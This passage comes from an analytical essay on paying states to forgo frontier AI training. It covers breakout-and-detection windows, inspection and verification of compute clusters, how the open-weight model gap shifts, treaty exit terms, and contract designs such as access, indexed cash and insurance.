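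For the window to reach 6.89 months, a follower with as much compute as the leader must start at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum is 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. At today's open-weight gap of about four months, the window reaches 6.89 months only if the follower has no more than about 18% of the leader's compute.

Monitoring that deters a rational government may not prevent a breakout. At the minimum intensity, a country that attempts a breakout anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% with a 12-month window would require a monitoring intensity m of 0.19, more than three times what the countries would pay for. A payer that mainly fears an accident with a new model should therefore want closer checks than the compliance condition requires.

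### Whether the temptation or the window shrinks faster

A small gap lowers ξ, because a breakout gives the state less of an advantage over the models it can download, but it also shortens w. If the payoff from a breakout falls from 3.2 to 2.8, the temptation is ln(1.8 / 1.5), or 0.182. The table shows the monitoring needed for both payoffs and both of Gan's windows.

| Payoff from a breakout | Temptation, ξ | m needed if w = 12 | m needed if w = 4.4 |
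|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.383 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| 2.8 | 0.182 | 0.015 | 0.041 |

With the shorter window and the lower payoff, the countries need an m of 0.041, which is feasible but higher than the 0.032 they needed with the longer window and the higher payoff. The required m rose because the window shrank by 63% while the temptation fell by only 52%. To offset the shorter window, the payoff from a breakout would have to fall to about 2.73, which would cut its advantage over cooperation by two thirds.

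The monitoring needed depends on the ratio ξ / w, so a small gap reduces it only if the temptation ξ falls by a larger proportion than the window w does.

Whether a small gap makes verification unnecessary for open-weight models depends on what makes a breakout attractive. Suppose first that the advantage of a breakout over cooperation is proportional to the capability loss, L(g). If the advantage is 0.7 at a gap of 12 months, it is 0.28 at 4 months. For a follower with equal compute, the window falls from 7.0 months to 3.2. The monitoring needed barely changes, from 0.055 at 12 months to 0.053 at 4, because the advantage and the window are both roughly proportional to the gap when it is small, and their effects cancel.

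Suppose that only half of the advantage depends on the gap, and the rest comes from prestige or the hope of strategic control. At 4 months the advantage is 0.49, and the monitoring needed rises to 0.087, which is too expensive. As the gap approaches zero, the fixed half of the advantage remains but the window disappears, so no amount of monitoring is enough. Gan finds the same for two countries of equal capability, where any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement between them can start only if a breakout needs a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive.

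Verification gets easier if a smaller gap reduces the temptation to cheat without reducing the time available to detect cheating. This is unlikely between two leading rivals but may be common among the states a payer would approach.

### Two rivals that pause and a third state that abstains

Gan's numbers are weak evidence about any real agreement. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The monitoring cost is also invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Halving it would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, short enough for an agreement with the equal-compute follower. Doubling it would rule out an agreement even in the main example.

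Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out does pass the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the highest level of capability first once it restarts on schedule. The breakout therefore pays only if a temporary lead is worth having. The relation between temptation, time and monitoring is more reliable than any of the dates, since it follows from a few lines of algebra. (The window also shrinks during a pause as compute grows.)

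The larger difficulty is that both of Gan's countries pause, whereas in the bargain considered here the leading developers keep training and a third state abstains. A state that breaks out must therefore catch up with a frontier that is still advancing. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, the leader needs less than 1% of its compute to keep up that pace. A third state that cheats would therefore gain the use of a somewhat better model, worth up to 3.6 units a year in the illustration, but hardly any chance of strategic control.

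Aarne and Petrie's model of a treaty between two major powers gives a similar result. They suppose that winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cooperation is then stable if the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. Quick detection keeps that chance near one half. They count defeat as no better than catastrophe, which probably understates the temptation to cheat. A state with 2,000 chips would have little such temptation, no matter how late its cheating was noticed.

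The window for detection also differs if the payer fears one more frontier developer. It then runs from the start of the secret training until the state has a finished model. With 12,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a little over three months, however far behind open-weight models are. A smaller gap therefore reduces the temptation to cheat without shortening the window. In the earlier example with the extra penalty of 10 units, the chance of detection had to be 25% at a gap of 4 months and 46% at 12. If inspectors have three months, this requires an m of 0.10 for the 4-month gap and 0.20 for the 12-month gap, so the smaller gap halves the monitoring needed.

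Late discovery is also useful here, unlike in Gan's game. A payer that learns of a secret run a year afterwards can stop paying and ask others to stop selling chips. That prospect may deter the state even if inspectors are unlikely to catch the run in progress. Late discovery doesn't help a payer that wanted to prevent the model from existing, since by then the state may have used the model or had the weights stolen.

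Open-weight models can shorten the window in another way, because a state may train a downloaded model further instead of starting from nothing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits such training, but 2,000 H100s could exceed the limit in thirteen hours, before any inspector could respond. How much capability a state could gain this way is uncertain, but the easier it is to improve public models, the less a payer can rely on the length of a full training run.

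A group of middle powers pooling hundreds of billions of dollars would be much more like Gan's follower. Its members could hope for a share of control as well as a better model, and they could buy enough compute to catch up quickly. A payer would need to watch such a group far more closely than a single state with a modest cluster, even if both used the same open-weight models today.

### What inspectors could find

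Time is useful only if inspectors can find the training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this depends on the size of the facility. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

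How easily the payer can detect a violation therefore depends on the training limit. At the speed implied by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s need about sixteen weeks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a container with 100 of them could do 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The payer can watch from space for the large new facilities needed to break a 10²⁶ limit, but a state could break a 10²⁴ limit with one container behind a warehouse.

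The figure of 10,000 chips comes from one open-source analysis, where a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Sales records help, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Even if investigators traced most of the rest, about a million might remain untraced, and a secret cluster of 12,000 would be about 1% of those.

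Inspectors would also have to establish what declared chips are doing, for example by measuring their power use and network traffic or by rerunning a sample of the declared work. Open-weight models give every state a good reason to own a cluster, but the hypothetical state could use its 2,000 chips to serve Kimi K3 to its ministries during the day and train a new model at night. Better open models will mean more such clusters to inspect.

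A state could also do much of the preparation without a large cluster. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious programme would eventually need more chips. But inspectors who count time only from the start of the large run will have missed the earlier work.

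Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, and many rely on people instead of chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward for reporting secret training would cost the payer little until somebody claimed it. The list also includes resident auditors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews and lie detectors. A leading power might accept some of these in exchange for the same access to its rival, but a state seems less likely to accept them for a payment of 4.3 units.

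### The risk of being inspected

Gan counts the cost of monitoring only in money and other resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this cost is usually negligible compared with that of an arms race, and that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might learn. Information that confirms compliance can also help an adversary plan an attack or judge how weak the inspected state is.

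The model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned (the security requirement). If the first requires more openness than the second allows, no agreement is possible. When inspections reveal nothing the monitoring state could exploit, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the two sides can add more inspections.

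Like the lower limit in Gan's model, the transparency requirement rises when a state can arm faster or gain more by arming. The upper limit in Gan's model is what the countries are willing to spend, so cheaper inspections always help there, whereas a state worried about its secrets may refuse even a free inspection.

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could safely have accepted full inspections if they had revealed only whether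 it had such weapons, and that the 2003 war could then have been avoided.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. The powers reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and only inspections could have shown whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

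A data centre with 10,000 chips is closer to a battleship, while a 2,000-chip cluster that runs government services is closer to an aircraft factory. A payer may be able to monitor the large sites with its own satellites. Under a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check compliance and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites, in wording borrowed from the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems. But better sensors may not always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, points out that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, which can make transparency more dangerous.

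A state with little at stake may be the least willing to accept inspectors. Let Z be the state's yearly loss from being inspected, including exposed secrets and domestic objections. At a price of 4.3 units, the state gains only 0.7 from the bargain before counting Z, so it will refuse if Z is larger than 0.7. The payer with the constant gain of 6 can raise the price to 5.0, which covers a Z of up to 1.4. If Z is larger than 1.4, there is no bargain, even though the state would lose only 3.6 from the promise itself.

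Z depends on what else inspectors might see, so nothing suggests that it falls as open-weight models improve. If the gap shrank to 2 months, the state's capability loss would be 1.9 units, and the same payer could cover a Z of up to 3.1. The state might then charge more for admitting inspectors than for giving up frontier training, which a payer whose own gain shrinks with the gap could not afford.

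Z depends heavily on where the chips are. If a university or a commercial cloud company owns the cluster, inspectors will see little of military value, though customers may object to anyone examining their data. If the intelligence service uses the same machines, the state has much more to fear from inspection. It could reduce the risk by moving its declared chips to a civilian site. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors thoroughly monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. For AI, the payer would then have to rely on satellites, sales records and whistleblowers to find undeclared clusters.

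Narrower inspections can also help. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they could not accept these at their own sites. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Power and network measurements might similarly distinguish training from ordinary use at a data centre without exposing the model or its users' data.

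The state may also prefer inspectors from a neutral body that tells the payer only whether the state has complied. It would have to trust that body to keep everything else from the payer, and Iraq's experience gives it some reason to doubt this. A payer should be careful about treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of secret training, because a government that gains 0.7 units from the bargain may decide that the money isn't worth having foreign inspectors in its data centre.

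## How the bargain changes when the gap moves

The price a state and a payer agree on has to hold for years, but the gap can change within months. In the illustration made for this text, the state loses 3.6 units a year at a gap of 4 months, and a payer that splits the surplus evenly pays it 4.3. If the gap widens to 9 months, the loss doubles to 7.2, leaving the state 2.9 units a year worse off than it would be without the agreement. The loss reaches 4.3 at a gap of only 4.8 months, so a widening of less than a month cancels the state's gain from signing.

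The loss can also grow while the gap stays the same. The examples so far have held the value of frontier AI at 20 units a year. If that value grew by 5% a month, as the formula assumes, it would be about 36 after a year, and the state would lose 6.6 units from a four-month gap. The examples below keep the value at 20 to isolate the effect of the gap.

### Chips, copying and closed weights

In late 2026, chips were the most visible cause of change in the gap. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100s in data centres outside the United States. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed insiders, Moonshot rents the computing power it trains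 on, mostly abroad, and expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. The report adds that Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now have to wait until 2027.

Slower releases widen the average gap even if each new model arrives as close to the frontier as before. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind the frontier at release, the developer is five months behind on average and eight at worst. With twelve months between releases, it is eight months behind on average and fourteen at worst. Other developers will partly fill these intervals. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November and claims it matches models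 up to four times its size.

Chip controls may also make developers more willing to publish weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* partly attributed Chinese openness in 2025 to a shortage of chips for serving customers. A company that can't host its own model can publish it and let foreign firms with better hardware run it. Chip controls could therefore weaken Chinese models while keeping them freely available.

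Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. According to The Business Times, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of distillation's effect by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's author suspects that followers gain slightly more than that, because they can also buy older training data cheaply and use methods others have already tested.

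These figures compare countries rather than open and closed models. But Chinese developers publish the best open weights, so whatever delays those developers usually delays open models too. With a 13-month gap, the state in the illustration would lose 9.6 units a year.

American developers have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a coding model still has to show the code it writes, which a competitor can test and train on. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead.

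Gan's model gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of restriction. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. But one may be much harder to halve than the other. A 10% cut in either the follower's own research or its learning from the leader adds about 0.6 months.

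The gap also depends on whether developers release their models' weights. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 4. Others may do the same because, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, it is hard to earn money from free models, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Governments also have a security reason to restrict releases. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will license, lock down or allow the release of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

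Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so withholding the next model widens the gap only gradually, until another open model becomes the most advanced one available. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and Amazon's open models stayed about six months behind the frontier, the gap would settle near six months, at a loss of 5.2 units a year.

### The nine-month estimate

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It starts from a gap of three to six months, which it credits to Mozilla. It cites Reuters for Z.ai's delay, Bloomberg for unused computing capacity in Asia, and The Information for DeepSeek's difficulties with distillation defences. It gives no source for the nine-month figure, which isn't in the Reuters report and appears to be the article's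 own judgement of how much delay the new obstacles will add.

The article also cites Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that this result, from October, concerns cyber capabilities, so it can't confirm that the general gap has widened. ChinaTalk's author also arrives at nine months, but by adding two months for unreleased models to an average American lead of seven. That figure therefore describes the present and includes models the public can't use.

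Mozilla's fit instead implies that the gap is shrinking, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. In one month, open models make the progress that took closed models 5.5 / 3.9, or 1.41, months, so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months. A lag of 4.4 months would fall to 1.9 months after half a year. The state would then lose 1.8 units a year, a quarter of what it would lose with a nine-month lag.

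Mozilla's data end in September, before the new chip rule, so the fit can't reflect the rule's effects. Copying alone would also leave open-weight developers behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a developer that could instantly reimplement a rival's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept advancing. To overtake their rivals, open-weight developers would have to find more improvements of their own.

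Earlier forecasts give little reason to be confident that the gap will close or widen. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, expected China to match American models within the year, but by late 2026 it still had not. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted a technology executive who thought the gap would soon disappear. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world at the time but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3% in October, but that figure doesn't directly measure how many months behind China is.

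The chip rule and the distillation defences make a wider gap more likely than a narrower one in 2027. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the frontier in early December, so the widening was still a forecast. A payer would be wise to plan for a gap of anywhere from two to nine months.

Measurements will also be slow to show a change in the gap. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. All the measured lags are backward-looking. A developer that has just released a good model but lost access to the chips for its next one still looks close behind, although its forward-looking gap has already grown.

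### Three agreements and their effect on the gap

In the bargain considered so far, only follower states abstain. Their promise barely affects the gap, because they were producing neither frontier models nor the best open ones. The gap depends on decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few companies. The forgoing state has no influence over these decisions, but the payer may well have some. If the United States paid other countries to abstain while tightening its controls on China, it would increase what those countries lose by abstaining. Anthropic's post about two scenarios for 2028 bases the favourable one on tighter export controls and action against distillation. Anthropic sells frontier models, so it would also gain from weaker competitors.

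The same controls can also make it harder for a state to train its own frontier models if it refuses the bargain. The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. A state that can't buy the chips gives up less by promising not to train, even if the open models it relies on get worse.

An agreement could also include the developers that release open weights and have them stop training. A payer has a good reason to want this, since otherwise the capabilities the state forgoes appear for free a few months later. But the frontier keeps advancing while the open models stay the same, so a four-month gap grows to 9 months after five months and 16 months after a year. The state's loss rises from 3.6 units to 7.2 and then to 11.0, because its free substitute falls further behind the frontier.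 The payer with the constant gain can pay no more than 5.0, which stops covering the loss within two months of the halt. The payer with the proportional gain could still afford the deal after a year, at a price of at least 11.0.

The effect on the forgoing state is the same if these developers keep training but stop publishing. This is worse for the payer, because the companies would still have the models and somebody could steal them.

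A complete halt in open releases would be hard to achieve. Dozens of Chinese developers would have to join, along with American and European ones, and any developer that stayed out would limit how far the gap could widen. China would also have little reason to stop its companies while American ones continued. A halt is more likely to come from Beijing's security policy, which would hurt the forgoing state just as much, or from an agreement that also binds the leaders.

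If the leaders pause too and everybody complies, the capability gap stays the same, but the lag in calendar months becomes misleading. After a year's pause, the best open model matches a closed model that is 16 months old, but the newest closed model is 12 months old. The gap is still four months of progress, and the state still loses 3.6 units. The value of frontier AI may also grow more slowly when models stop improving, which would help keep the price steady.

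If the leaders pause and open-weight developers continue, the gap closes and the loss disappears with it. As in Gan's model, this takes longer than the size of the lag suggests. *America First*, an essay on slowing American AI, argues that slower progress in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere, since they borrow from American ones.

ChinaTalk considers milder restraints, such as limits on American laboratories' computing power or research methods, which would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If the laboratories instead held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the balance between the laboratories might hardly change. The gap between released models would still look smaller at first, because the newest closed models on the market would be six months older. A payer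 that looked only at released models could conclude that the state was giving up almost nothing, even though the state's own laboratory could have had much stronger models.

The table compares the outcomes after a year, starting from a gap of 4 months.

| Agreement | Gap after a year | State's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only follower states abstain | 4 months, or 9 if the November forecast is right | 3.6, or 7.2 |
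| Open-weight developers also stop | 16 months | 11.0 |
| Open-weight developers stop, except one that trails by 6 months | 6 months | 5.2 |
| Leaders pause too, and all comply | 4 months of progress | 3.6 |
| Leaders pause, open-weight developers carry on | Close to zero | Close to zero |

### Two promises that weaken in opposite directions

If the gap widens to 9 months, the state has a reason to leave the deal, because it receives 4.3 units and loses 7.2 by not training. At 2 months, the state loses only 1.9 units, and it is the payer that has a reason to leave. A payer with a proportional gain gets 2.3 units of benefit for a payment of 4.3 and a checking cost of 1, so it loses 3 units a year by continuing. A payer with a constant gain still comes out 0.7 ahead, but it knows that the state would now accept less than half the price.

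If the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 9 months next year, the state's expected loss is 4.6 units, so a price of 4.3 would be too low even if both sides were certain to stay. If both are free to leave, the state leaves when the gap widens, and the payer with the proportional gain leaves when it narrows.

A state that expects the payments to stop will ask for more money up front, but paying early leaves the payer less to withhold if the state cheats. The state's threat to resume training weakens as its researchers leave and its chips age, so the payer can later offer less than it would have needed to at the start.

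A wider gap also gives more states a reason to ask for payment. If a state's own model would trail the frontier by six months, training adds nothing when open-weight models are four months behind, but is worth 2.1 units a year, before costs, when they are nine months behind. The example state for which the cost of training exceeds its other benefits by 4 units would forgo training without payment at a gap of four months, but would want 3.2 units at nine. The payer would have to pay more for each promise and obtain promises from more states.

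American policy could make this worse. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who wanted stricter controls on China so that the United States would have room to slow down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian also quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". A state that accepts American payment should therefore expect the United States to keep widening the gap. An American promise to pause once the lead is big enough would give that state little assurance if nobody has said how big that is.

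### Gan's agreement clock

During a general pause, the time available to answer a breakout can shrink even though the backward-looking gap stays the same. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so the later a follower breaks the pause, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. This catch-up time, the forward-looking gap, falls from 12 months on the first day to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

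After 18.9 months, the window falls below the critical 6.89 months, and the countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would have only 0.70 left after paying for them, less than the 1.0 it expects from an open race. A fixed inspection standard also fails as the window shrinks. Finding a breakout within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time the breakout was found.

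The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on invented inputs. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of Gan's three-year pause. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to month 25.5, because cooperation then carries less risk and is worth more to both. The shrinking window is more dependable than any of these dates because it follows from the growth in computing power alone.

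Something similar could happen in a state that abstains while others keep training. The hypothetical state has 2,000 H100s, which it uses to run open models. If its computing power also doubled every six months, it would have the equivalent of 32,000 after two years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about a year and a half today, would then take about five weeks. The state wouldn't have broken any promise, and the gap might still be four months, but inspectors would have far less time to catch a secret run. An agreement that limits only the size of training runs wouldn't prevent this growth in computing power.

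### Finke's exit terms and the four-month notice

A state has little recourse under international law if its loss from abstaining grows. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave a treaty over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A wider gap would probably fail this test, because the parties can easily foresee it and because the state's obligation stays the same even though it loses more by abstaining. The state therefore needs an exit right in the agreement.

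Finke writes about a different agreement, in which NATO members and China would limit the computing power used for training. He wants it to run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. These are sensible tests of whether training has become safe, but they don't address whether a state is paid enough to forgo it, and the state's loss could double while every safety condition remained unmet.

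Finke would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He is thinking of a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has now acquired the chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider began training. Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

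In the bargain considered here, the promise doesn't cover the leading developers from the start, so this reason for the clause doesn't carry over well. Four months' notice is also short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

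The four-month notice period is about as long as the current gap. This is a coincidence, since Finke derives the period from construction times, but it is useful. If open models stay four months behind, then on the day the notice ends the state can download a model as good as the frontier was when it gave notice. The state loses little by waiting, and there is time for a better offer. But the state is more likely to leave when the gap has widened. If the gap is nine months, the model it can download that day is only as good as the frontier was five months before it gave notice. Its uncompensated loss during the notice period is about 1 unit, which is probably small enough for it to wait instead of cheating.

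Four months' notice looks adequate for the other parties if the leaving state still has to buy its chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 12,000 H100s takes a little over three months, so the other parties would have about seven months between the announcement and a finished model. They could use that time to negotiate or to ask suppliers to stop selling chips. If the state already had the chips, they would have to check that it didn't start training before the four months were up.

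Four months' notice is too short when the payer is the one leaving. The state would collect another 1.4 units during that time, but even at the fastest construction pace on record, it would need about seven months to build a data centre and finish a model, and longer if it had to rehire its researchers. The payer could use the threat of leaving to push down the price, so the state has good reason to ask the payer for a longer notice period than the state itself must give.

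## Contract terms for small and changing gaps

A fixed payment of 4.3 units gives the state a small gain when the gap is 4 months but leaves it 2.9 units a year short when the gap is 9 months. The two sides can avoid this by tying the payment to the gap. Alternatively, the payer can buy something whose cost to the state doesn't depend on the gap, such as the right to inspect the state's data centres.

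### Access to frontier models

The payer can give the state access to the kind of model it has promised not to build. In the illustration made for this text, the state already has an open-weight model g months old, so access to closed models a months old is worth

L(g) − L(a)

if a is smaller than g, and nothing otherwise. The table compares access with cash, in units a year.

| Payment | Worth at 4 months | Worth at 9 months | Worth at 12 months |
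|---|---|---|---|
| Access to current models | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Access to models 2 months old | 1.7 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Access to models 6 months old | 0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Fixed cash | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Cash indexed to the gap | 4.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Insurance above a 6-month gap | 0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

Access to current frontier models makes up for exactly what the state loses, however far behind open-weight models are, so nobody has to measure the gap. When the gap is small, even a short delay in access leaves much of the loss uncovered. Access to models that are two months old covers less than half of the loss when the gap is 4 months, but almost four fifths when it is 12 months.

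Access also reduces the temptation to cheat. A state that receives cash can still recover 3.6 units by training in secret, but one that already uses the frontier model has no capability left to recover, so it gains nothing from secret training when X and T cancel. A state that wants its own model for prestige or independence would still be tempted.

Access to the models may also cost the payer less than it is worth to the state. If serving the models costs a third of their value to the state, the payer with the constant gain could cover the state's loss at a 12-month gap for 3.0 units. It would have to pay 9.0 units in cash to cover the same loss, and it can afford only 5.0.

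The state may be able to buy this access anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to promote its AI abroad for its own strategic reasons. If the state can buy current models at a reasonable price, its loss is smaller than L(g), and an offer of the same models adds only a discount or a guarantee. Access is most worth negotiating for when the public can't get it, as with unreleased models or cyber tools without the usual safeguards, but a payer worried about misuse will be least willing to share those.

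The supplier can also revoke access. Clare and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. A change of government alone may alter the terms. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and storage of advanced model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect.

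A deposit with a neutral bank could protect the state, which would receive the money if the supplier cut off its access without cause. The deposit would match what the state would lose while it built a data centre and trained its own model. If that takes at least seven months, the state would lose 2.1 units over that time at a gap of 4 months, 4.2 at 9 and 5.3 at 12. At a gap of 4 months, the payer also has little leverage over a state that misbehaves, because open-weight models replace most of what the state would lose.

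### Indexed cash and insurance

A simple index would pay the state its loss plus 0.7 units, which keeps the state's gain constant and moves the whole risk of a wider gap to the payer. The payer whose own gain is constant would reach its limit of 5.0 at a gap of only 4.8 months. It could cap the payment at 5.0, and the state would still at least break even until the gap reached 5.8 months. Beyond that, the contract would have to release the state from its promise or give it something other than cash.

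When the gap is small, indexing doesn't help the payer whose gain is proportional to it. At 2 months, the state receives 2.6 units under the index, but the promise is worth only 1.3 units to that payer after checking.

An unpaid promise with insurance is cheaper. The state forgoes training without a fee, and the payer compensates it only for losses beyond those at a trigger gap, say six months. For a gap of g months above the trigger, the payer owes L(g) − L(6), so it owes nothing at 4 months and 2.1 units at 9. If the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 9 months next year, the payer should expect to pay about 1 unit, plus 1 for checking. The payout stays below its limit of 5.0 units until the gap passes 14 months.

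Only a state that would hold back without payment at today's gap is likely to accept this. The example state whose training costs exceed its other benefits by 4 units is a good candidate. A six-month trigger would leave it slightly underpaid, because it would bear the first 5.2 units of loss and save only 4 by not training. A trigger at four and a half months would cover it fully. It would then be paid only when it might otherwise start training, which removes much of the doubt about whether the payment changes what it does.

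Insurance against a gap of more than six months is worth the same as access to six-month-old closed models. The payer could therefore provide the insurance in kind, by guaranteeing access to every closed model more than six months old. The guarantee would be worth nothing today and would gain value automatically if open-weight models fell more than six months behind.

Insurance also makes an American payer bear part of the cost of its own export controls. If the controls widened the gap from 4 months to 9, the payer would owe 2.1 units a year to every state it had insured. But it would owe the most when it had the most reason to abandon the agreement, and by then a state might have forgone frontier training for years without receiving anything. Money paid into a fund in advance would be more credible than a promise to pay later, especially given how far governments fell short of the estimated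 need in the Multilateral Fund's last negotiations.

Clare and colleagues describe several options, including a share of AI companies' profits, which would follow the value of AI instead of the size of the gap. If AI became more valuable, payments indexed only to the gap in months would not cover the state's extra loss, while a profit share would rise if profits grew too. A profit share would respond less reliably to changes in the gap, though closed developers may well earn more when their free competitors are further behind.

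### Who measures the gap

Published estimates of the gap differ too much for an indexed contract to work. The three-month gap that Raschka measured in early December implies a loss of 2.8 units, while the six months that Epoch AI finds under its stricter rule implies 5.2. The difference of 2.4 units is more than three times what the state gains from the deal. Finke cites another Epoch estimate, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A contract using that estimate would put the loss at 5.9 units, although the estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models.

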